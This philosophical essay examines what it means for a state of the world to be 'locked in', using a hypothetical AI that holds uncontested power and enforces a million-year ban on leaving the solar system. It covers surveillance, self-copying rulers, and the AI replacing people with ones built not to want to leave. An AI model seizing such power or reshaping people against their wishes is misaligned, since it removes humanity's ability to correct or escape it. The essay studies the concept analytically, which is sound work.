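# Lock-in and reversible commitment: when an AI counts as having locked in a state

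## What lock-in means, and the case of an AI that can stop

In writing about the long-run future, "lock-in" means that an important feature of civilisation has become settled for a very long time, such as who governs, which values the powerful hold, or whether any people are left. Most recent writers on lock-in focus on artificial intelligence because they think it could keep a society on one course for far longer than any human regime has. They disagree about what counts as locked in, as a single imagined case can show.

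Suppose an AI holds uncontested power over Earth and everything people have built around the Sun. It bans settlement beyond the solar system. Its monitors watch every shipyard, and its craft turn back anything that heads for another star. No person or rival machine could defeat it. The AI could end the ban at any moment by sending one order, which would take almost no effort or resources, and nothing in its construction prevents it from doing so. It never sends the order, and a million years later the ban still stands.

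Two observers might disagree about whether the ban was locked in. One says it wasn't, because the AI could have ended it with one order on any day of those million years, so the ban was just a choice the AI kept making. The other says it was, because anyone who understood the AI well in the first year could have predicted that the ban would still be there a million years later, and an order the AI was never going to send made no difference to the people who wanted to leave. The two can agree on every fact in the record, including how strong the AI was, how easy the order was to send, and how likely the AI was to send it in any given century, and still disagree about what "locked in" should mean.

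Whether the ban counts as locked in matters because people could make bad mistakes based on the answer. They may conclude that there was no great hurry to prevent the ban if they hear that it isn't locked in, or give up trying to change the AI's mind if they hear that it is.

The case is a simplified version of one in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper describes a "dominant institution" that AI systems run and that no outside power can challenge. Finnveden and his coauthors think such an institution would need to watch other actors for only a few purposes, including stopping anyone from leaving its domain for uninhabited parts of space.

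### Goals, power, processes and states

A *state* is a condition of the world at some level of detail, here "settlement beyond the solar system is banned". A *process* is the continuing activity that maintains a state, here the watching and turning back. An *exit option* is an action that would end the state, specified by who can take it and what it would require of them. The AI has one, since it can end the ban with a single order. The inhabitants have none, unless a hopeless rebellion counts. So a claim that "there was a way out" should specify who could take it and what it would require. A *reversible commitment* is a course of action that an agent has adopted and intends to keep to, where an exit option stays open to the agent or to someone else. The million-year ban is an example because the AI can still end it.

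The AI might keep the ban on distant colonies as a *final goal*, which is something an agent wants for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, which is something it wants as a means. Perhaps it simply wants people to stay near the Sun. More plausibly, it wants something else, such as peace, and expects distant colonies to threaten it. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it may meet. One possible policy is "Keep the ban for as long as colonies could start a war", and an AI that followed it to the letter would lift the ban if colonies ever became harmless. Another is "Keep the ban whatever happens". Both policies produce the same behaviour while the danger lasts, so an onlooker might not be able to tell which one the AI had been following, even after a million years of enforcement.

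Writers use "locked in" to describe at least four things: an agent's goals, its hold on power, the process it runs, and the state that results. One of these can be locked in while another is not, but they are easy to confuse in the running example because all four last a million years.

The peace-seeking AI shows that goals can outlast a state, since it would lift the ban without any change in its goals. A reader commenting on the forum release of *AGI and lock in* suggests a stranger case, in which a civilisation has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. One of its AIs then encounters a convincing argument for a more efficient way to produce pleasure. The argument exploits a flaw in how the civilisation's AIs reason, and the new design actually produces something else. The locked-in value is still officially in force, but the world fills up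 with something the founders never intended.

Power can also persist while goals change. Robin Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, but their values often change greatly. William MacAskill, the philosopher whose book Hanson was reviewing, writes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a world dictator might later reflect at length on his values or hand over power, so a dictatorship need not commit the world to one particular future. Goals can survive the people who held them. If rulers could choose the preferences of the beings who come after them, their values would persist even after all the rulers had died. MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the persistence of any individual or regime.

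Finally, a state can persist without the process that first produced it. MacAskill expects that the subjects of a dictatorship with advanced AI would support it, because someone would have designed them to, and a ruler who is certain that nobody will rebel does not need surveillance. In the case of the ban, the AI might, after some thousands of years, replace the inhabitants with people who have no wish to leave, and then scrap its patrols. The ban would remain in force with nobody enforcing it. By then, the one order to lift the ban might not achieve much, because the inhabitants would still not want to leave.

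### Where the term comes from

The idea is older than the present use of the word. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, an idea he first published in 2002. A singleton could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom imagines a machine that is almost undetectable in daily life and only enforces certain background conditions, much like the AI in the running example. He also thought that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

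Under Bostrom's definition, a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. So an AI that wanted to remain the only top-level power would have a reason to ban independent colonies even if it had no opinion about where people ought to live. The ban would then help protect the AI's power, which the AI needs to enforce the ban.

Bostrom's note does not contain the word "lock-in". Being locked in is central to Ord's (2020) account of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice*. He defines existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, that is, getting "locked into a bad set of futures". He sorts the catastrophes by which aspects of the future get locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He counts a future as locked in when its key aspects have become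 almost impossible to change.

In *Value lock-in notes* (2021), the physicist Jess Riedel asked whether it would be technically feasible to fix an AI's goals permanently, given artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as a human. Using Bostrom's term "singleton", he wrote that if an AGI singleton has values that do not change, those values are locked in. Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* drew on these notes but used "lock-in" more broadly, for cases where things like who is in power or which religions and ideologies dominate stay the same indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Karnofsky acknowledged that this was one of the less developed parts of his case for the importance of the present century. He also distinguished being able to lock a society in from deciding to do it, since a government might have the means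 and decline to use them.

MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* popularized the idea of value lock-in, the lasting restriction of powerful actors to a narrow set of values. Hanson complained that MacAskill had mixed up two processes that could cause it. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, and competition among many evolving groups gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Hanson's conceptual point seems right, because values that win by competition can be very hard to dislodge even when no agent is maintaining them and nobody could give an order to release them.

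*AGI and Lock-in*, published in October 2022 and based partly on an unfinished report by Riedel, shifted the definition from whether a feature can be escaped to how predictable it is. Roughly, a feature becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. MacAskill considers this the best definition he knows of, but he objects in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that the word "lock-in" suggests a condition nobody can leave. It therefore fails to capture rulers who could change their society but won't, and he thinks they are among the central cases people want the word for. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", for effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and that change its expected value. *Here Are The Pathways*, a later LessWrong post, grants that MacAskill's term may be more precise but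 keeps "lock-in" because it is short and gets the point across.

### Why advanced AI raised the question

Many rulers have wanted to keep their societies unchanged forever, and Karnofsky lists what stopped them. They died, and much changed when their successors took over. New generations replaced old ones. No government could watch or control everything in its territory, and droughts and shortages disrupted its plans. Outsiders could attack. He thinks technology could remove most of these sources of change, though outside attack is the most likely to remain. The AI in the running example faces no outsiders, by assumption.

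The evidence on how much a ruler's death matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, according to which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg's figure is even roughly right, a ruler who still depends on human generals gains little from immortality.

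Copying is the larger change because a ruler could also replace his generals with copies of himself. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or train an AGI to imitate it very closely, and had then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The regime would no longer be able to fall from within in the usual ways, which depend on essential supporters wanting something different from the ruler.

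Digital copies can also be exact. *AGI and lock in* calculates how much extra storage this would take. Ordinary computer memory has an error rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which gives a single stored bit only about a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years uncorrupted. If a system stores every bit five times and resets all five copies to the majority value once a day, an error gets through only when at least three copies flip on the same day. A petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) then has about a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without one error. Over the million years of the running example, the chance of any error is about one in ten million. These figures don't count accidents to whole sites, such as earthquakes or careless deletion. Guarding against those by keeping the whole system at five separate sites brings the total to 25 times the original storage, which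 would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data but trivial for the minds of a few decision-makers.

The scheme assumes that someone keeps replacing the hardware and that errors occur independently in each copy. It also protects only a record, and it is harder to know whether a working AI's goals would stay fixed. If the AI keeps learning, its goals might drift away from its stored specification. Hanson notes that software, which does not die either, often changes and "consistently rots". But exact copying means we can no longer count on every arrangement decaying in time because nobody can pass it on intact.

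### What a definition has to settle

A definition of lock-in has to specify which feature of the world is locked in. Suppose the AI always bans interstellar settlement, but allows unmanned probes to other stars in its first century and forbids them in its thousandth. The ban on settlement has stayed the same, while the rules on interstellar travel as a whole have changed. People who disagree about whether the situation is locked in or changeable may be describing the same history at different levels of detail.

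A definition of lock-in must specify how long a feature has to last, and the published thresholds differ widely. *Here Are The Pathways* counts centuries as long enough. Finnveden and colleagues require at least millions of years for global value lock-in, and they accept cases that end after a billion years when another civilisation arrives. MacAskill's measure is relative to how long civilisation lasts. A ban of one million years easily meets the first threshold and is borderline under the second. Under MacAskill's measure it could be brief, because it would cover only a millionth of the life of a civilisation that lasted a trillion years.

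If lock-in depends on what can be predicted, its definition also needs to specify whose predictions count. In the tenth year of the ban, an ordinary inhabitant who knows little about the AI might give even odds that it will relent within a century, while an engineer who has studied its policy might put the chance at one in a million. Without a specified observer, the ban would count as locked in for the engineer but not for the inhabitant.

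It also has to specify whose attempts the feature is secure against. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, if nothing else could change its values. The ban is similar, with the AI in the place of those people. It is secure against every shipbuilder, rebel and natural disaster in the solar system, but not against the AI.

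## Lock-in defined as having no way out

The ability definition counts a state as locked in if no relevant actor can end it, or can do so only at prohibitive cost. In Ord's version, the key aspects of a locked-in future are almost impossible to change, but he doesn't specify for whom. The AI in the running example could lift its ban on interstellar settlement in a moment, while the people living under the ban have no hope of lifting it.

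That question has different answers for Ord's own examples. *What is Lock-In*, a survey of definitions written for the group Formation Research, lists the three kinds of permanent dystopia he describes. In an undesired dystopia, people dislike their world but can hardly ever coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the world as it is and imposes it on everyone else. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have and are wrong about how good it is. People in an undesired dystopia might get out if they all acted together. The rulers of an enforced dystopia could end it by themselves, and the only obstacle to leaving a desired one may be that nobody wants to. Ord calls all three unrecoverable, so he can't mean that nobody has the physical means to change them. The ban resembles an enforced dystopia, with the AI as the small group.

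### Irreversible changes

Writers on the environment have had similar trouble with the word "irreversible". *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) says the word is poorly defined in the literature on decisions. It defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the functional performance of a system. Reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. Where a change falls on this scale depends on how long its effects last, what it would cost to revoke, and whether anything could substitute for what it destroyed.

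The ability definition concerns only the state, which can be easy to revoke even though some of its effects are irreversible. The AI can revoke the ban with almost no effort even in its millionth year, but that does nothing for the people who wanted to leave in the first century and died near the Sun. Later settlers might nearly make up for this loss if what matters is that somebody settles other stars, but not if what matters is that those particular people should have been free to go.

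Verbruggen also allows the difficulty of revoking an action to change over time. In the ban's tenth year, the shipyards and crews are still there. After ten thousand years, one order would still end the ban, but people might have to relearn how to build a starship before lifting the ban made any difference.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, use Verbruggen's account to explain what makes a technology transformative. A change is irreversible if its effects last, undoing it is impossible or ruinously expensive, and nothing could substitute for what it created, destroyed or damaged. Since it is hard to be sure that anything is irreversible in theory, they use "practically irreversible", meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse the change. They give the example of abolishing electricity, which would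 very likely kill a catastrophic number of people by disrupting things like healthcare and trade.

"Motivated group" can be read in two ways. It could mean a group that actually wants the change. The ban is then practically irreversible, because the people who want to leave can't defeat the AI, and the AI doesn't want to let them go. It could also mean any group, supposing it wanted the change. The ban is then easy to reverse, because the AI could lift it. The electricity example doesn't settle which reading is right, because nobody could easily abolish electricity even if they wanted to.

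In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) examined 91 articles that made substantive use of these concepts and found that about three quarters did not define them. They distinguish a categorical sense, in which reversal is impossible, as with extinction, from a relative sense, in which a change is irreversible on a timescale that matters to people but perhaps not on a longer one. The relevant timescale also varies. Two influential studies of climate tipping points use a "political" horizon of less than a century and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Most claims that people can't escape an arrangement are relative, so they should include a number of years.

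### A model of ways out

The ability definition can be made more exact with a simple model. Start with the possible states of the world, and mark those in which the ban is in force. In each state, an actor can choose among some actions, each of which has a cost. Given some assumption about how everyone else behaves and how chance events turn out, each policy the actor might follow yields a probability that the ban will end within a certain time. The actor's chance of exit is the highest probability it can achieve within its budget:

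*E*(*i*, *s*, *c*, *t*) is the maximum probability that the ban ends within time *t*, starting from state *s*, over all policies available to actor *i* at a total cost of at most *c*.

The ban is locked in for actor *i* if *E* is below some threshold, such as 1%. It is locked in without qualification if *E* is below the threshold for every relevant actor, including any group that can act together.

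A policy should count as available only if the actor could pick it out using what the actor knows. Suppose the AI's builders left behind a twelve-digit code that ends the ban, and nobody alive knows it. If typing in the right code straight away counted as an available policy, anyone with a keyboard could end the ban. Someone who tries one new code every second has about a 0.25% chance of finding the right one in eighty years. This is below 1%, so the ban is locked in for that person. But a family that passed the job down the generations would be certain to find the code within about 32,000 years.

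### Being able to stay and being unable to leave

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics about keeping systems within limits, has two terms that apply here. For the set of states in which the ban is in force, the *viability kernel* contains the starting points from which at least one policy keeps the ban in force forever, and the *invariance kernel* contains those from which every policy does. If the AI chooses the policy, the present state is only in the viability kernel, because the AI can keep the ban or end it. If the inhabitants choose, with the AI's patrols treated as part of their surroundings, the present state is in both kernels, because nothing the inhabitants do will end the ban.

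The ability definition is about the invariance kernel, with allowances for cost and small probabilities. A reversible commitment by the AI is in the viability kernel but not the invariance kernel. Many arguments about AI and lock-in also concern the viability kernel, since they are about whether someone could keep a state going. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions run by AGI could faithfully pursue almost any values until an outside force stopped them or the values themselves implied stopping. This doesn't tell us whether the people who set up such an institution could later change its goals. The paper acknowledges that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build one whose goals they couldn't change.

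For a lasting exit, people must reach a state from which they can keep the ban from coming back. These states make up the viability kernel of the set of states without a ban. If the AI lifted the ban for only an afternoon, the ban would end, but nobody could travel far before it returned. One independent colony might be enough for a lasting exit. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* discusses the possibility that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled one could hold it indefinitely. An AI that expected this would have to stop even the first ship to keep the ban permanent.

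Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, have used reachability to measure the damage an AI does. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to discourage such programs from causing needless side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. They scored each state's reachability by how many steps the program would need to get there. With a typical discount of 10% per step, a state ten steps away scores about 0.35, and a state the program can never reach again scores zero. The program loses reward when its actions make states less reachable than if it had done nothing.

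The score measures what the program itself can reach, so an AI that imposed the ban might receive only a small penalty, because it could lift the ban in one step. Alexander Turner and colleagues later developed attainable utility preservation, which measures how well the program could pursue a range of other goals instead of which states it could reach, but this still considers only the program's own abilities. Parand Alamdari and colleagues came closer to what the inhabitants would care about by making a program's reward depend partly on how well others in its environment could expect to do afterwards.

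### Three actors under the ban

For the AI, the chance of ending the ban within a day is close to 1, and doing so takes almost no time or energy, so the ban isn't locked in for the AI at any sensible threshold. The cost here should be the effort and resources that the order to lift the ban takes. If the AI wants peace and expects a war to follow, we could count the war as a cost too, but then "prohibitively costly" would just mean "very unwelcome", and we would be asking whether the AI is willing to end the ban, which is a separate question from whether it is able to.

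The ban is locked in for any inhabitant or shipyard acting alone, because the patrols would turn back everything they launched.

It is less clear whether a later coalition has a way out. Suppose the AI is a little weaker than in the original case, so that its patrols can turn back at most 5,000 ships a year, and that after some thousands of years people live in 100 habitats that can each build 100 ships a year. A habitat that acts alone gets no ships through, but if 51 habitats launch together, at least 100 ships get away. The organisers, who all live in one habitat, first have to recruit fifty others under constant surveillance. If each approach carries a 5% chance that the AI finds out and stops the plan, they have about an 8% chance of getting through all fifty undetected. The coalition therefore has a way out if the threshold is 1%, but not if it is 10%. It could lack a way out even if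 everyone wanted to leave. People would then be in something like an undesired dystopia as well as an enforced one, because the difficulty of acting together is part of what keeps them there.

In the ban's first century there might have been only ten habitats, and no coalition could have overwhelmed the patrols. The ban would then have been locked in for the people alive at the time but not for their distant descendants. The earlier people could even have improved their descendants' chances of ending it, for example by teaching their children to build ships. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly note that advanced AI might reverse changes that people had considered practically irreversible. So anyone who says a state is locked in because nobody can end it should say whether "nobody" includes people who haven't been born yet.

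Whether the ban is locked in therefore depends largely on who counts as "relevant" in the ability definition. If the AI is a relevant actor, the ban isn't locked in. If only the inhabitants are relevant, it depends on whether they can act as a group, how long they have, and how small a chance still counts as a way out.

### Exits that people could pay for

Economists who study technology have examined similar questions about cost. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which technologies compete for adoption and each one improves as more people adopt it. Small chance events can then decide which technology wins, and the economy can become locked in to one that may not be the most efficient.

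Suppose technologies A and B each gain 0.1 in value for every existing user, and the next buyers would value B at 5 more than A if both had the same number of users. Once A is more than 50 users ahead, even these buyers choose A. When A is 60 users ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 per buyer would get them to choose B. When A is 1,000 users ahead, the subsidy has to be more than 95.

Arthur's lock-in means that standard taxes or subsidies can't easily change the path. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), similarly describes market shares as locked in because standard marginal policies can't always influence them. A government willing to pay 96 per buyer, or to outlaw A, could still get people to use B. In the model above, Arthur's lock-in applies to an actor with a small budget *c*, and the budget needed for an exit grows as A's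 lead grows.

Leaving a locked-in state can be hard partly because others have to leave too. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, discusses railway gauge, the distance between the two rails. New railways have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred a different one, and existing railways are reluctant to convert unless their neighbours do. Converting therefore involves coordinating with neighbours as well as paying to move the rails, so several railways might gain from a change that none of them would make alone. The QWERTY keyboard, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also describe as locked in, is similar because any typist can switch to another layout but can't change what everyone else uses.

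An arrangement that is hard to leave is not necessarily a mistake. In using the term "lock-in", Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone follow the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, separating the claim that a path persists from any judgement of its quality. Someone who says that history has determined which technology we use might mean only that early events affected later ones. They might also mean that the result turned out worse than an alternative, although nobody had the knowledge to avoid it. A much stronger claim is that the result is worse and that people have, or had, a feasible way to recognise and achieve the better one. The persistence is a remediable error only in this last case.

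Suppose converting a country's railways to a new gauge would cost 10 billion dollars and save 6 billion. The country can afford to convert, but it is right not to. The cost is prohibitive if that means "more than the exit is worth", but not if it means "more than the country has". The ability definition works better with the second meaning, because under the first, every arrangement that people could change but sensibly keep would count as locked in.

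Whether the ban was an error is also a separate question from whether anyone can end it. If the AI's builders knew that the ban would do more harm than good, and could easily have given it an expiry date, it is a remediable error in the economists' sense, even if no human can remedy it now. But if distant colonies would have started a terrible war, the ban may not have been an error, and the inhabitants would still be unable to end it.

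### Agents built not to want a change

Finnveden and colleagues raise the main objection to the ability definition. Applying it requires specifying which entities count and which options they have, which they say is often difficult, for instance with "entities created to disprefer certain changes".

An AI that reconsiders the ban every year and decides to keep it has the option of ending it, while an AI without a transmitter does not. It is less clear what to say if the builders gave the AI an aversion to lifting the ban so strong that no argument could ever outweigh it, or designed it so that the idea of lifting the ban never occurs to it. This AI has a working transmitter and the order is short, but it may not have the option of sending it.

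Two simple rules for deciding which options an AI has both fail. Under the first, an AI has the option of doing anything its hardware could carry out, so a chess program has the option of writing a peace treaty as long as its computer can display text. Under the second, an AI has only the options that its program could actually lead it to take. If the program is deterministic and we hold fixed everything it will observe, it will only ever do one thing in each situation, so it would never have an option that it didn't use. Asking whether the AI can end the ban would then be the same as asking whether it will, and the ability definition would give much the same answers as its rival, which is based on what an observer could predict.

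The same difficulty could arise for people. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who uses future technology to ensure that no new evidence could ever rationally change his mind about his faith. Afterwards he is as physically able to walk out of his temple as he was before. Some people will say he still has the option of leaving his religion, and others will say he has given up that option. The model doesn't settle this disagreement, because it takes the set of available policies as given.

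I think this is a serious problem for any claim that the ban isn't locked in because the AI could end it.

It weakens claims about the inhabitants much less. They want to leave and have ships, but the patrols stop them, so it is clear which options they have. The ban can be locked in for them whatever we conclude about the AI.

The best reason to keep the ability definition is that a remaining option matters to anyone who may come to want it. Suppose two versions of the ban are each forecast to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in the next thousand years. In the first, the inhabitants know a code that would end the ban, but they are so content that they will almost certainly never use it. In the second, there is no code, and the ban ends only if the patrols break down by accident. If a later generation wants to leave, it can do so in the first version but almost certainly can't in the second.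 The code also protects the inhabitants if the forecast was wrong about what people would want.

Finnveden and his coauthors concede that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to lock in someone's current best guess about how society should look from a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind but remains open to doing so. They also suggest that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It is hard to explain what is good about such an institution without saying that the voters can change it.

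Under this defence, it matters who holds the option. The people who may want to leave the solar system can't send the order that would let them go. The AI can send it, but that helps them only if there is some chance that it will.

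## Lock-in defined as a predictable future

An observer can estimate how likely the AI is to lift its ban without first deciding whether the AI is able to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of such estimates, so they don't have to determine which options an AI really has.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterward. The uncertainty falls because far fewer possibilities still have more than a trivial probability.

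Suppose that before anyone has built the AI, a well-informed observer considers four possible outcomes a million years from now. People might settle other stars freely, settle them only with a permit, settle only a few nearby ones, or never leave the solar system. The observer gives each outcome a 25% chance. After the AI takes power, the observer gives the last outcome a 97% chance and each of the others 1%. By this definition, the ban on leaving the solar system is now locked in, even though the AI could still lift it with one order.

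Lock-in doesn't require anyone to enforce it. Finnveden and colleagues' examples of lock-in events include human extinction and a future in which many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions, making global coordination permanently impossible. Extinction would lock in the absence of humans, but not necessarily the absence of civilisation. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that some other species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived.

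Finnveden and his coauthors are most concerned with *global value lock-in*. Before it happens, powerful actors might still end up with many different values. Afterwards, all of them hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it, though their values may still change within it. Because this condition covers every powerful actor, it is hard to meet when there are many. If there are 100, and each has an independent 1% chance of someday adopting outside values, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Under the ban, the AI is the only powerful actor, so a 1% chance that it adopts outside values is a 1% chance for the whole civilisation. The inhabitants aren't powerful, so their values don't count.

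### How much uncertainty has to go

The definition puts no number on "notable" uncertainty or on how far it has to fall. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, is one way to supply a number. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Four outcomes at 25% each carry 2 bits of uncertainty, as much as two fair coin tosses. Outcomes at 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% carry about 0.24 bits, so the AI's rise to power removed about 88% of the observer's uncertainty about settlement.

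Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Tipping Points*, similarly suggest identifying the moment when a social system tips by changes in the probability distribution over its future states, which they measure as both a reduction in entropy and a divergence between distributions. They also point out that the variable that jumps need not be the one that was changing. Human rights in a country might deteriorate gradually until an uprising suddenly becomes possible. In the same way, the AI might add patrol craft a few at a time, and the chance of slipping past them might stay fairly high until the patrols can cover every route, then drop sharply.

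A fall in entropy doesn't capture every change that matters. Suppose the observer starts out 97% confident of free settlement, with 1% on each of the other outcomes. An AI that almost nobody expected then takes over, and the 97% moves to the ban. The entropy is 0.24 bits both before and after, even though the most likely future has changed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another, is about 6.3 bits. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* has trouble with this case too, because it requires notable uncertainty beforehand. It can count the ban as locked in only if the observer was unsure who would win for some period in between, perhaps during the takeover itself.

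The figures also depend on how finely the observer divides the outcomes. Say the ban could take 97 equally likely forms, which differ in whether probes may leave, who runs the shipyards and so on. If the observer counts each form separately and leaves the other three futures undivided, the AI's rise increases the entropy from about 3.65 bits to about 6.64. The observer is then less able to predict which of these 100 futures people will get, despite being much better able to predict whether they will leave.

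### The hyper-informed observer

If anyone's being able to predict the future were enough for lock-in, an inhabitant could lock in the future by reading the engineers' notes on the AI's policy, even though nothing about the AI had changed.

Finnveden and colleagues want to rule this out without relying on a fully objective probability. They use a "pseudo-objective" probability, roughly the forecast of a hyper-informed observer who has seen the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours. Some things are too unpredictable even for this observer, who can only give odds on the weather, for example, or on which genes people will be born with.

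The definition works only if the observer is ignorant of something. An observer who knew everything about a deterministic world would have no uncertainty to lose, so nothing could become locked in. Arthur made much the same point about markets in 1983. He imagines an island where cars arrive more or less all at once and the drivers don't care which side of the road they use. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, and something as small as a dog running into the road might decide which side wins. Arthur thinks someone with infinitely detailed knowledge of such events could presumably predict the winning side. The outcome is undetermined only for an observer with limited knowledge, so he defines "historical small events" as those this observer doesn't know about.

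Arthur treats predictability and lock-in as separate. In one version of his model, all the buyers have the same tastes. The first chooses technology A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and this continues until A has the whole market. Anyone who knew the buyers' tastes could have predicted this from the start, but Arthur still describes the choice as increasingly locked in, because small policy changes can't overcome A's advantage. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, A's victory never *becomes* locked in, since it was never uncertain. Likewise, no later event could lock in the long-run future if Darwinian competition were bound to produce beings that cared only about reproducing. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions this view as one on which the future is basically determined today.

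People who are not hyper-informed can still use the definition, because they can be uncertain about what the observer would predict. Finnveden and his coauthors consider this its main virtue. It lets them say that an institution is 50% likely to be very stable, meaning there is a 50% chance that the observer would give it a very high probability of lasting a very long time.

To see why that is useful, compare two bans that the AI's engineers each give a 50% chance of lasting. With the first, they don't know whether the AI's policy is to keep the ban forever or to lift it within a century. The hyper-informed observer does know, so the ban is either locked in already or sure to end, and the engineers could find out which by studying the AI. With the second, the AI will lift the ban if a certain radioactive atom decays this century, which has a 50% chance of happening. The observer is as unsure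 as the engineers, so the ban isn't locked in yet, and studying the AI wouldn't tell them whether it will last.

It is hard to say how much the observer should know about the AI's own future reasoning. Perhaps the only way to find out whether the AI will change its mind in 500,000 years is to run an exact copy of it through 500,000 years of experience. If the observer is allowed to use the result, the ban might have been locked in from the first day. If the AI's reasoning counts as effectively unpredictable, like the weather, the ban might not be locked in until much later. Imagining millions of similar civilisations doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on how similar they have to be. Suppose 90% of civilisations with such a ban still have it after a million years, but 100% of those whose AI has exactly the same design as ours do. The observer could reasonably put the chance that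 our ban lasts a million years at either 90% or nearly 100%.

This seems more serious than the vagueness of "notable" because it could change the verdict on the ban. Anyone who applies the definition to an AI should say whether the observer is assumed to know the AI's design, its policy, or everything it will ever think.

### Predictable states and lasting states

Finnveden gave a different test in an interview with Future Matters, a newsletter about the long-term future. He described lock-in as "predictable stability", meaning that a property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* calls such a property "very stable" and defines lock-in separately, by the drop in uncertainty about the long run.

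The two tests give different results for a ban that is sure to end in year 14, say because the AI's defences will be ready by then and it will no longer fear distant colonies. If the observer is also sure that the AI will never bring the ban back, the long-run outcome is already predictable in year one. By the paper's test, free settlement is then locked in thirteen years before anyone may leave. By the test in the interview, neither the ban nor free settlement is locked in, because the ban won't last and free settlement hasn't started.

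A state can also last without having been predictable. The observer might give a ban a 1 in 10 chance of lasting a million years, and the ban might then last that long by luck. In its first year, it would not have counted as locked in under either test.

Some features are predictable only in the aggregate. Suppose the AI tosses a coin each New Year to decide whether people may leave during the coming year, and is certain to do so for a million years. Nobody can predict better than chance whether people will be allowed to leave in a particular year, such as the year 700,000. But the share of years in which they are allowed to leave will almost certainly be between 49.8% and 50.2%. The coin-tossing rule and this long-run share are locked in under both tests.

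Finnveden and colleagues also consider a society that never settles down. Many stable arrangements currently seem possible, so if all of them ever became permanently very unlikely, something must have ruled them out. That suggests at least some minimal stabilisation had already taken place. Under the paper's test, endless change would then be a locked-in feature of that society.

### MacAskill's preference for path-dependence

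In *Better Futures*, which collects *Persistent Path-Dependence* and other essays, MacAskill (2025) rejects the ability definition because some rulers could change their society but won't. He then considers defining a locked-in state as one that persists with high probability.

In a note, he gives two mathematical models of this idea. One is an absorbing state in a Markov process, which is a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. Once the system enters an absorbing state, it never leaves. The other is an attracting fixed point, a state that a continuously changing system converges to and stays in, like a ball settling at the bottom of a valley.

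MacAskill objects that whether a state counts as locked in depends on how broadly we describe it. If we describe it too broadly, too much counts as locked in. His example is a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours with its most glaring flaws removed and plenty of the things people now want. If it lasted for thousands of years, its science, art and governments might change constantly, and it wouldn't seem locked in, but a sufficiently broad description would make it one persisting state. If we describe states too narrowly, we miss real cases, such as a society that can never get out of a cycle of boom and bust, because its condition keeps changing even though it is confined to a narrow range of paths.

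MacAskill allows that persistence could mean staying within some region of possible states, so a cycle of boom and bust could count as persistent. Someone would still have to choose the size of the region. He says that permanently fixed ownership of star systems wouldn't be lock-in, since ideas could still spread and change things, though someone who cared mainly about who owned which star would presumably disagree.

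He thinks it matters more that an event can strongly determine what eventually happens even if nothing in place at the time persists. For example, either the US or China might become the dominant power after someone creates aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people and pursues the goals its makers intended. Even if the form of government later changed dramatically, which country became dominant could still affect the expected value of the very long-run future.

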